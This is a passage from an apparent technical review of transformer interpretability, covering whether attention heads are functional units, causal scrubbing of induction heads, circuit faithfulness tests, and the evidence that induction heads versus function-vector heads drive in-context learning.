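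Most of the new heads were inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests that random starting weights are part of the cause, because the outputs of attention layers occupy relatively few directions. It divides the new heads into groups, one for each original head, and starts each group within the directions that its original head uses. This greatly reduced the number of inactive heads and improved the reconstruction. But because the original heads now influence where the new ones start, a finding that the new heads follow the boundaries between the original ones would carry less weight.

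### A previous-token function that spans heads

Researchers usually treat the previous-token head as one of the clearest examples of a head with a single role. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines one in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The paper's method uses weight components that can span heads and are trained so that only a few matter on any given input. One query component and one key component, both active on more than 96 percent of tokens, together raise attention to recent tokens. This effect is clearest in the previous-token head but also occurs in several other heads in the same layer.

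Removing one component of the query sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query components had no visible effect. The heads also seemed to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, though the evidence was weak. If so, together they may carry forward more information about the previous token than one head could alone.

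The same head puts only about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. It also attends to punctuation, line breaks and brackets, which depends on a different key component. Nearly every other head in the layer shares some of this behaviour, each over its own range of distances. The head is therefore the main contributor to previous-token attention and one of many heads that attend to punctuation, line breaks and brackets. A similar arrangement in GPT-2 small might help explain why removing its previous-token head did so little damage in Wang's experiment, but GPT-2 small is a different model.

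### One head with several functions

A head can combine unrelated functions without much interference if they are rarely needed at the same position. One set of query and key directions can match brackets and another can match dates, and the head attends to whichever is present. Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim (2023) described such a head in a four-layer transformer. It did qualitatively different things depending on the current token and its context. Other examples, cited by He and colleagues, are "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and 1 into 2, but also copy tokens, form acronyms and help choose a number greater than an earlier one. A more recent example is the line-width head that Luger and colleagues studied, which also links the two halves of a split year.

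Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate how many heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected by hand the ten features that drew most heavily on it. They concluded that at least 90 percent do.

The estimate depends on what counts as unrelated. An autoencoder might give a head separate features for "board" and "you", and both could be cases of one induction rule. A vague or wrong label can also make a head seem to have several jobs. If a head labeled as attending to surnames turns out to attend to first names as well, it may always have had the single function of finding names. The supposed multiple-choice head could be a mistake of this kind, since Luger and colleagues now think it copies any relevant content. Ten features chosen from thousands also give little evidence of how much of a head's behavior each role accounts for.

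*Beyond Components* (2025) looks for several functions inside a head without training new units. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

W_OV = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Here v_k is the direction that part k reads, u_k is the direction it writes, and σ_k is its strength. The read directions are at right angles to one another, as are the write directions. All the parts together reproduce the head exactly, so any error comes from leaving out the weak parts. The paper reports that heads known for a single role, such as the name mover, contain several overlapping functions that line up with different directions. The tests used standard tasks, such as choosing the right name or pronoun, which have little bearing on induction heads.

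The parts are required to be at right angles for mathematical convenience, but the feature directions a model uses need not be. If a head reads two features whose directions are 40 degrees apart, no two of these parts can line up with both, and at least one will be a mixture. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) makes a similar point about where heads attend, arguing that each feature is more likely to correspond to a small combination of singular directions than to a single one. Some of the directions in *Beyond Components* also remained hard to interpret.

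### The case for the head as a unit

Induction heads give the best reason to keep studying heads, even if many of them do other things as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched Pythia models for the components behind copying, with a separate search for each band of token frequency. In the 1-billion-parameter model, every head labelled as an induction head belonged to the core that all the bands shared. In the 410-million-parameter model, seven out of eight did. If different heads handled copying for rare and common tokens, the searches should have found different heads. The result supports treating induction heads as having a general function, though it doesn't show that they do nothing besides copying.

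The transcoder results fit this, since their induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. He et al. also regard induction as a function that single heads mostly implement, despite their shared "you" head, and ask why induction is implemented this way when other functions aren't. One plausible answer is that copying is useful in nearly every text, so a model gains more from giving such an important function its own head than from saving the space.

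Outside induction, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the components that matter for different tasks and finds that the shared ones are nearly all MLP layers, while the attention heads are mostly specific to one task. This suggests that heads are more selective than MLP layers. But an MLP layer is much larger than one head, so it has more ways to be useful in several tasks.

Replacement units also have problems. If a unit leaves a tenth of a layer's output unexplained, the missing part may contain the interaction between heads that a researcher wants to find. He and colleagues found that Lorsa and autoencoders tend to fail on the same tokens and in similar directions, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers also choose the number of units, the sparsity and the starting weights. A set of thousands of new heads will include narrow ones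 even if the model uses one broad rule. He and colleagues acknowledge that the groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads that share query and key weights look much like ordinary heads. The model computes a separate softmax for each original head but not for each learned unit.

How widely a function is spread across heads also depends on training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains existing models further to make their attention sparse. Afterwards, substantially fewer heads were enough to explain 90 percent of the behaviour on a copying task in both GPT-2 and OLMo. The original models therefore didn't need all the heads they used for this task, and researchers may be able to make heads easier to interpret through further training.

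### Telling a specialised head from a share

The usual removal test can't distinguish the two cases by itself, because removing a specialised head and removing one partner in a joint function can both spoil the answer. It helps to do the reverse as well, and keep one head in the layer while replacing the others' outputs with averages or with outputs from another text. The phrases with "keep" show what to look for. To keep the example simple, suppose the replaced head contributes nothing to these logits:

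| Head that still works | Completion after "keep it in" | Completion after "keep it under" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | "mind" | "wraps" |
| Only head 1 | "mind" | "mind" |
| Only head 2 | No preference | "bay" |

Head 1 is specialised for the first phrase but shares the work of completing the second with another head. Whether a head is specialised or shares a function therefore depends on the particular function and inputs. If either head alone could complete the second phrase, the two would be redundant for that phrase instead of sharing the work.

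One can also compare the head's output with the whole layer's in the direction of interest. If the head writes 3 and the layer writes 0, the next step is to find which other head writes the −3 and whether it does so on a broad sample of text. If the same head always does, the pair is a sensible unit to study. If the other head changes with the context, as it does between "in" and "under", neither the first head nor a fixed pair describes the function.

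Learned units can provide a further test if the researcher trains two versions, as Jermyn and colleagues did. One version restricts each unit to a single head, and the other lets a unit use several. If the restricted version captures a function equally well, there is little reason to describe the function as shared. If it takes several units to capture what the unrestricted version captures in one, the function probably spans heads. Repeating the training from different starting weights shows whether the split is stable.

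The most direct way to test whether a head has several functions is to disable one and see whether the others remain. Franco and Crovella, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), look for the smallest part of the residual stream, and the fewest earlier components writing to it, that a head needs to attend to a given token. If two behaviours depend on different parts, researchers can block them separately. In the four-layer model, attention to the previous token and attention to punctuation use the same query component but different key components. Removing the query component would therefore damage both behaviours and make them look like one function, while removing one of the key components should leave the other behaviour mostly intact.

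## Testing a full account of what a head does

Disabling a head's functions one at a time shows what each function depends on, but not how it works. "This head finds the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one, and copies it" is a much stronger claim than "this head matters for copying", because it implies that most of what goes into the head is irrelevant. If the stronger claim is true, the model should still copy correctly after all the irrelevant information is changed at once.

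### Causal scrubbing

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues turn this idea into a general procedure. The researcher first draws two graphs. One shows the model's actual computation, split into convenient pieces such as single heads. The other shows the hypothesis as a smaller graph whose nodes are simple facts about the input. A mapping links each fact to the piece of the model that supposedly computes it. Under the hypothesis, pieces without a link don't matter.

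For example, suppose a model takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that piece A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, piece B does the same for the second number, piece D checks whether either condition is true, and piece C does nothing useful. A's condition is true for both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so replacing A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second should not hurt the model's performance. C's activation can be replaced with its activation on any input.

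The full procedure makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows:

1. Pick a text and start from the model's output.
2. For each piece that feeds into the output and has a role in the hypothesis, pick another text at random for which the relevant fact is the same.
3. For the pieces with no role, use their activations on a random text.
4. Work backwards through the inputs of each important piece in the same way, until reaching the tokens.

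The final run combines activations from many texts, up to 51 in one of Redwood's experiments. If L is the loss, the result is the share of performance that survives:

(L_ablated − L_scrubbed) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

The score is 100 percent if scrubbing does no harm and 0 if scrubbing does as much harm as a chosen baseline ablation. The score can also be negative or exceed 100 percent.

### The test on induction heads

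*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a model with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no MLPs. The researchers identified two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They tested only predictions that followed tokens chosen because induction tends to help after them. The intact model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from another text. The hypotheses were meant to explain this difference of 0.053.

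The first hypothesis was the standard account. In this account, the induction heads' queries depend only on the current token's embedding, and their values only on the embedding of the token they attend to. Their keys depend only on what the previous-token head writes when it attends one position back. The researchers tested each part separately and then all three together, and revised the hypothesis several times. The table gives the percentage of the difference recovered.

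| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Adds matching on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

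The standard account is weakest on the queries, where scrubbing everything except the current token's embedding removed about half of the induction heads' contribution. One reason is that first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its vector in a predictable way, and an induction head can learn to use the changed vector. The second hypothesis allows for this but takes the first-layer attention patterns from another text, so the first-layer heads can contribute only what doesn't depend on where they attend in this text.

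The third hypothesis lets the induction heads compare the current token and the two before it. The fourth came from noticing that three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the last " Democratic" in one text, for example, one of these heads attended to every earlier " Democratic". Copies of a token have the same embedding, so the result is much the same as if the head had attended only to the current token. But the copies are in different places in each text, so an attention pattern taken from another text misses them.

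Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91 percent, but the account then no longer specified what they do. The researchers therefore replaced the three heads with the rule "attend only to the current token", which recovered 86 percent. Redwood Research's summary gives this as the final figure. The detailed post gives 89 percent, because its appendix adds a rough rule for cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend one position back. In "I've", for example, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

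A higher score is not always better, because a hypothesis that everything matters would recover 100 percent and explain nothing. One has to weigh the score against how specific the hypothesis is. These scores come from one small model and from tokens chosen to suit induction, and they were lower when the researchers included all tokens.

The 35 percent figure is hard to interpret. Some of the researchers who wrote the original induction-heads paper guessed roughly this figure in advance, so they evidently knew that the standard account was a simplification. A few months after publication, one of the Redwood researchers wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what such percentages meant. A low score could come from an account that is basically wrong, or from one that is mostly right but leaves out several small factors. According to another comment, Buck Shlegeris later credited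 these results with helping to persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of realistic models. Others were less pessimistic. One commenter thought the test might be too strict, and another reported that an explanation of a small model that does modular arithmetic had held up well.

A high score can be misleading too. If every surname in the test texts follows a title such as "Mrs", scrubbing can't distinguish a head that detects surnames from one that detects words after titles, because both hypotheses allow the same replacements. An incomplete account can also look better than it is if it leaves out a component that works against the right answer.

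### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Many studies test a less detailed claim, that a particular set of components and connections, called a circuit, performs a task. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for their circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences about Mary and John:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone behaves like the whole model. One ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains.
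- Completeness: the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, including backups. One removes the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, and checks that both change in the same way.
- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing superfluous. One removes each component and checks that performance changes, if necessary after removing others that could make up for it.

Suppose a model has many heads and either of two can do a certain task alone:

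| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every head in the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heads 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A circuit with only head 1 is faithful because it gives the right answer. It is incomplete because removing head 1 disables the circuit but not the model, which still has head 2. The circuit with both heads counts as minimal only because the test allows removing head 2 first, which makes head 1 necessary.

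### How the score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this figure depends heavily on the details of the test. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit used them. When Miller and colleagues ablated single connections instead, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" was larger in the circuit than in the full model. This is worrying because that version of the test best matches Wang and colleagues' claim. Using outputs from another text instead of averages tended to lower the score, and so did ablating at every position. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

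A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the differences first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200 percent, which average to 125 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a much higher score. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many prompts.

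Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation partly defines the circuit's task. Replacing activations with zeros removes even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute this. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to produce the right name.

Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation used, even in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. One connection in this model carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every text. Replacing its contents with zeros breaks the model, but replacing them with the contents from another text changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit but had searched for the circuit with replacements from other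 texts, so the search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three search methods recovered it perfectly.

How much of the model is left running also affects the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits for copying in Pythia models, once with only the connections that the search had selected and once with every outgoing connection from any component that was the source of a selected connection. The circuits' accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test.

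### Statistical tests of circuits

A percentage doesn't show whether a circuit is good enough, or whether a random part of the model would do as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
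- Independence: with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added.

Shi and colleagues applied three tests, for equivalence, independence and minimality, to six known circuits. Two came from models with weights compiled from a program, and both passed all three tests. Of the four circuits found in trained models, the induction circuit did best, passing independence and minimality but failing equivalence. A circuit for completing documentation in Python code passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for comparing years, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit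 and half of those in the year-comparison circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on nearly every input fails. The induction circuit also did better than random circuits with 30 percent of the model's connections, so its failure doesn't mean it is a poor description. Its pass on the independence test means only that the test detected no remaining relationship, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the test would miss a real one. The circuit also comes from a small transformer, where a complete description is easier to find.

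### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even an explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on every input. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways that were consistent with their activations.

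They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might carry them out. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and they could be matched to the neurons in 159 ways. The two algorithms use different intermediate steps, so they can't both be the one the network uses, but this test couldn't distinguish them.

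Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by an unnecessary connection, so the count probably overstates the number of distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring the simplest explanation would still leave more than one. XOR is also an unusually difficult case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, which leaves few ways to tell explanations apart. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

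If several explanations predict and control the network's behaviour equally well, someone who only wants to change what the model does may not need to choose between them. But predicting and controlling behaviour isn't enough to show that a head works by a particular algorithm.

### Variation across prompts, searches and models

Recent work extends the problem to larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A model has so many connections that different subsets can add up to almost the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small discrepancies don't change the prediction. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common for low-confidence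 answers and less common for high-confidence ones.

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran separate searches on common and rare tokens and found 75 copying circuits. Connections found with one kind of prompt usually helped on the others too, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The search seems to have chosen somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small models to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests did distinguish the two. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran a functional test on its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Deciding whether a structural difference matters therefore requires testing each circuit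 on the other circuits' prompts.

The circuit found also depends on the data used in the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly resampled the same prompts and searched again. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56 (the connections two circuits share divided by those that appear in either), which for circuits of equal size means that they share about 72 percent of their connections. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes some of the variation to differently worded prompts, which activate different circuits, and introduces a search method that is more stable under resampling. *Certified Circuits* (2026) achieves an average overlap of 0.97 between repeated runs, though on image models. A stable result is not necessarily correct, since a method could reliably pick the same one of several equally good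 circuits.

Separately trained networks can use different mechanisms even when they behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all reached perfect accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units in each network whose activations, when copied from another input, nearly always changed the output to match that input's answer. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that language models of about a billion parameters, from different families, also perform the same tasks with different circuits. A detailed account of an induction head in one model is therefore only a hypothesis about other models.

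### What an account should predict

When several accounts fit the existing tests, the best way to choose between them is to find a case where their predictions differ. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. The Redwood researcher who came to doubt the percentages suggested judging an explanation by whether it is useful, for example for constructing inputs that make the model fail.

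New inputs can separate two accounts of an induction head. One such input is the sequence X A B … Y A C … X A, where each letter is a token. If the head matches only the current token, any difference in its attention to B and C should come from their positions. If it matches several tokens, it should attend mainly to B, because B follows X A and the sequence ends in X A. The rule that induction works for any pair of tokens predicts that models copy rare tokens as accurately as common ones. Earlier work cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that models copy rare tokens less accurately, so the rule is incomplete.

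A good account should also predict particular mistakes. If the previous-token head attends from "ve" to "I", it records at "ve" that "I" came before it. At the next "I", the induction head should attend to "ve" and raise the logit for "ve", even though the correct next token is the apostrophe. An account in which the previous-token head always attends one position back doesn't predict this error.

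Editing the weights allows an even more specific prediction. Almost any account that gives the head a role in copying predicts that removing it will cause some loss. Suppose one instead changes the head's OV circuit so that attending to "Dursley" writes what attending to "Potter" used to write. At the second "Mrs", the head should still attend to "Dursley" but now raise the logit of "Potter", while its effect on other surnames stays the same. The model may still predict "Dursley" if other induction heads are copying it, so the test should measure the edited head's own contribution. If the head's attention also changes, or it doesn't raise the logit of "Potter" by about the expected amount, the account is wrong about what those weights do.

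## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

Even a complete account of how one head copies "Dursley" would not show how much a model's wider abilities depend on copying. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in large models, but they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Later studies support part of the hypothesis, but they also find that different heads matter for different kinds of in-context learning.

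### Six arguments of unequal strength

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with between one and 40 layers, and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They made six arguments and graded how strongly each one supports two claims: that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. The table gives the grades for the stronger claim, with a dash where they gave no grade.

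| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | – |
| Some induction heads also do abstract matching | – | – | Plausibility |
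| The known mechanism ought to help | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

For large models, the highest grade is "medium", and only the correlational evidence has that grade. The grades are higher for the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. For that claim, removing the heads counts as strong evidence in both groups of small models, and the mechanism counts as medium evidence in large ones.

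The in-context learning score jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as induction heads formed, and stayed there afterwards. The loss curve had a visible bump in the same period. Small models trained only on books went through the same transition. More than 75 percent of the final score appeared in this window, but Olsson and colleagues call it naive to read that figure as the share due to induction heads.

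They also raise the possibility of a shared cause. An induction head needs the output of an earlier head, so the window may be when a model first learns to combine its layers. Other combinations of heads could then form at the same time and improve prediction independently of induction heads. Large models have more heads, and so more room for such combinations. The researchers also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. And a constant score after the window doesn't imply a constant mechanism. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so keeping the loss at the 500th token 0.4 nats lower may take new mechanisms.

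The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than timing alone because the researchers intervened on something that induction heads need. Smeared keys include information about the preceding token, which lets a single layer do induction. With them, one-layer models went through the transition too. Two-layer models went through it earlier than usual, as one would expect if induction heads cause the jump in the score. But information about the preceding token might help a model in other ways too, and the researchers trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump, which leaves room for other mechanisms in larger models.

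Removing heads gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. In models with MLPs, some of it could come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which makes it harder to judge a head's importance by removing it. Similar heads can also mask one another's effects through the final normalisation. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction, and this result remains unexplained. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models, so their causal evidence only covers models with up to six layers.

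The other three arguments are weaker. The translation and pattern-matching heads described earlier show that a head can pass the random-token test and also match more abstractly, but not how much in-context learning depends on such heads. The argument from mechanism compares induction heads to nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar past case. These methods improve as cases accumulate, so induction heads ought to help more later in a text. This makes it very likely that they contribute something, but doesn't show how much. The argument from small models to large ones relies on their similar training curves. Olsson and colleagues ask where the mechanism would change, if it did, and why none of their measurements show the change, but they also note that large models often behave very differently from small ones.

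"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that its in-context learning score ended up at roughly 0.4 in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict every token better, but they gain most of this advantage in the first ten tokens, and the score only measures improvement after the 50th. This suggests that the score misses something important, because large models are far better than two-layer models at few-shot tasks, and a score that hardly differs between them can't be measuring that ability.

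### Heads that carry the task

Few-shot learning seems to depend more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. Suppose a prompt pairs several words with their opposites and ends with "big". The model has to work out that the task is to give an opposite, and then produce "small", which may not appear anywhere in the prompt. Two groups, one led by Eric Todd and the other by Roee Hendel, found that they could extract a vector representing such a task from a model. Adding this function vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task without any examples. Function-vector heads are the heads whose outputs supply this vector.

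Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They scored each head in three steps:

1. They averaged the head's output over many prompts for the same task.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
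3. They replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompts with the average from the intact ones, and measured how much more strongly the model predicted the right answer.

If the right answer has a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 percent of heads by induction score with the top 2 percent by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, the two groups had no heads in common, and in the rest they overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. Still, in most models, the function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing a large number of heads by one score therefore also removes many that rank high on the other.

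The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads matters for earlier experiments, including the removals by Crosbie and Shutova, which didn't control for it. Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1 to 20 percent of heads by each score, also without controlling for the overlap. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads lowered it further. They then repeated the test but spared the top 2 percent of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still caused a substantial drop, and the difference between the two grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

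However, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did. This difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt call the score the "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot learning.

They selected function-vector heads by their causal effect on few-shot answers but induction heads by their attention to random tokens, so one would expect the function-vector score to better predict how much removing heads hurts few-shot performance. They scored heads and tested removals on different tasks, which rules out the simplest form of circularity. But by sparing the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, they left out the induction heads most likely to affect few-shot answers. The result shows that strong induction attention isn't enough to make a head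 important for these tasks, though a head that scores high on both measures may still use induction when it helps with them.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into "writers" and "cancellers", so removing them all at once may combine opposite effects.

#### Which heads come first

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, after more than 30 billion tokens. These figures are approximate because Yin and Steinhardt looked at only eight checkpoints. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No induction head started out with a high function-vector score.

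One explanation is that a model learns induction first, and some induction heads then develop into something more useful for few-shot tasks. This would fit the order of events, but it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Another explanation is that the heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall as their attention diversifies. But if few-shot learning depended on that combination, heads with low induction scores should matter less, yet removing them still hurt few-shot learning a lot.

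The timing of gains in few-shot accuracy is also hard to explain with function-vector heads alone. Accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may produce the initial rise and function-vector heads the later improvement. They propose removing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads need them.

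### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar test by changing which tokens a model learns to predict. Ordinary training includes every token in the loss, but their method, Hapax, leaves out a token if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the text. When "Mrs Dursley" appears a second time, for example, the model's prediction of "Dursley" doesn't count toward the loss. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with Hapax, which excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens from the loss.

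By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. Learning from fewer tokens alone does not explain the gap. At step 5,000, a model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random had an accuracy of 93.5 percent, close to the ordinary model's 93.7 percent, while the Hapax model's was 13.3 percent. Only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads ever put more than 80 percent of its attention on the induction target, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

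Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 "abstractive" tasks, such as naming a country's capital, where the model has to generate the answer instead of finding it in the prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one may appear among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore also ran a version that excluded the correct answer from the examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with five examples per prompt.

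| Tasks and prompts | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard prompts | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All 34 tasks, answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Three whole-sentence tasks, standard prompts | 39.2 | 9.4 |
| Three whole-sentence tasks, answer kept out of the examples | 4.7 | 18.1 |

Few-shot accuracy can be misleading, as the whole-sentence tasks show. Most of the ordinary model's success on them disappeared when it could no longer repeat an answer from the examples. Across all the tasks, the Hapax model did about as well as the ordinary one with standard prompts and better when the examples excluded the answer. With those examples, both models began to improve at similar points in training. The Hapax model also developed function-vector heads, which mattered for these tasks.

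The Hapax model's advantage when the examples omit the right answer may partly come from its training rule. That rule excludes from the loss any position where the right next token has already followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so the model can learn to avoid earlier continuations. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it would learn that neither "Athens" nor "Beijing" can come after the last colon. This helps when the examples don't contain the right answer and hurts when they do. It would also fit the study's finding that, among the ten heads with the strongest prefix matching, six in the Hapax model lowered the right token's logit on repeated sequences, compared with two in the ordinary model. The evidence that abstractive learning survives with much less copying is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves.

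The experiment doesn't show that induction heads are unnecessary, because copying didn't disappear. Some prefix matching may come from a model's initial random weights. When Şahin and colleagues gave an untrained model the output of a trained layer, which contained information about preceding tokens, the highest prefix-matching score among the untrained model's later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. A stricter version of Hapax, which also excluded close variants of repeated pairs, reduced copying by 89 percent. When the answer was kept out of the prompt, this model did better than the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. With standard prompts, it did better on only 7 of 24, but the stricter rule had excluded more than half of all tokens and may have removed much else that was worth learning.

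The absolute accuracies are low, at 6.1 and 4.3 percent for single-word translation, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, though additional runs and two 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. Training stopped at step 19,900, soon after the step at which function-vector heads first appeared in Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models. Copying might matter more or matter less during the long period in which those heads continue to strengthen.

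The most informative result for Olsson and colleagues' argument comes from Şahin and colleagues, who recalculated the in-context learning score using only positions where copying an earlier pair could not give the right token. On these positions, the ordinary model no longer showed the sudden jump, and the Hapax model did at least as well. The jump from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats therefore seems to reflect mainly the ability to copy. Induction heads probably explain that jump, but it isn't a jump in in-context learning generally.

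### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis covered both literal copying and the looser matching that their translation and pattern-matching heads perform. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that do something like this looser matching, but most of these were not the heads that copy random tokens.

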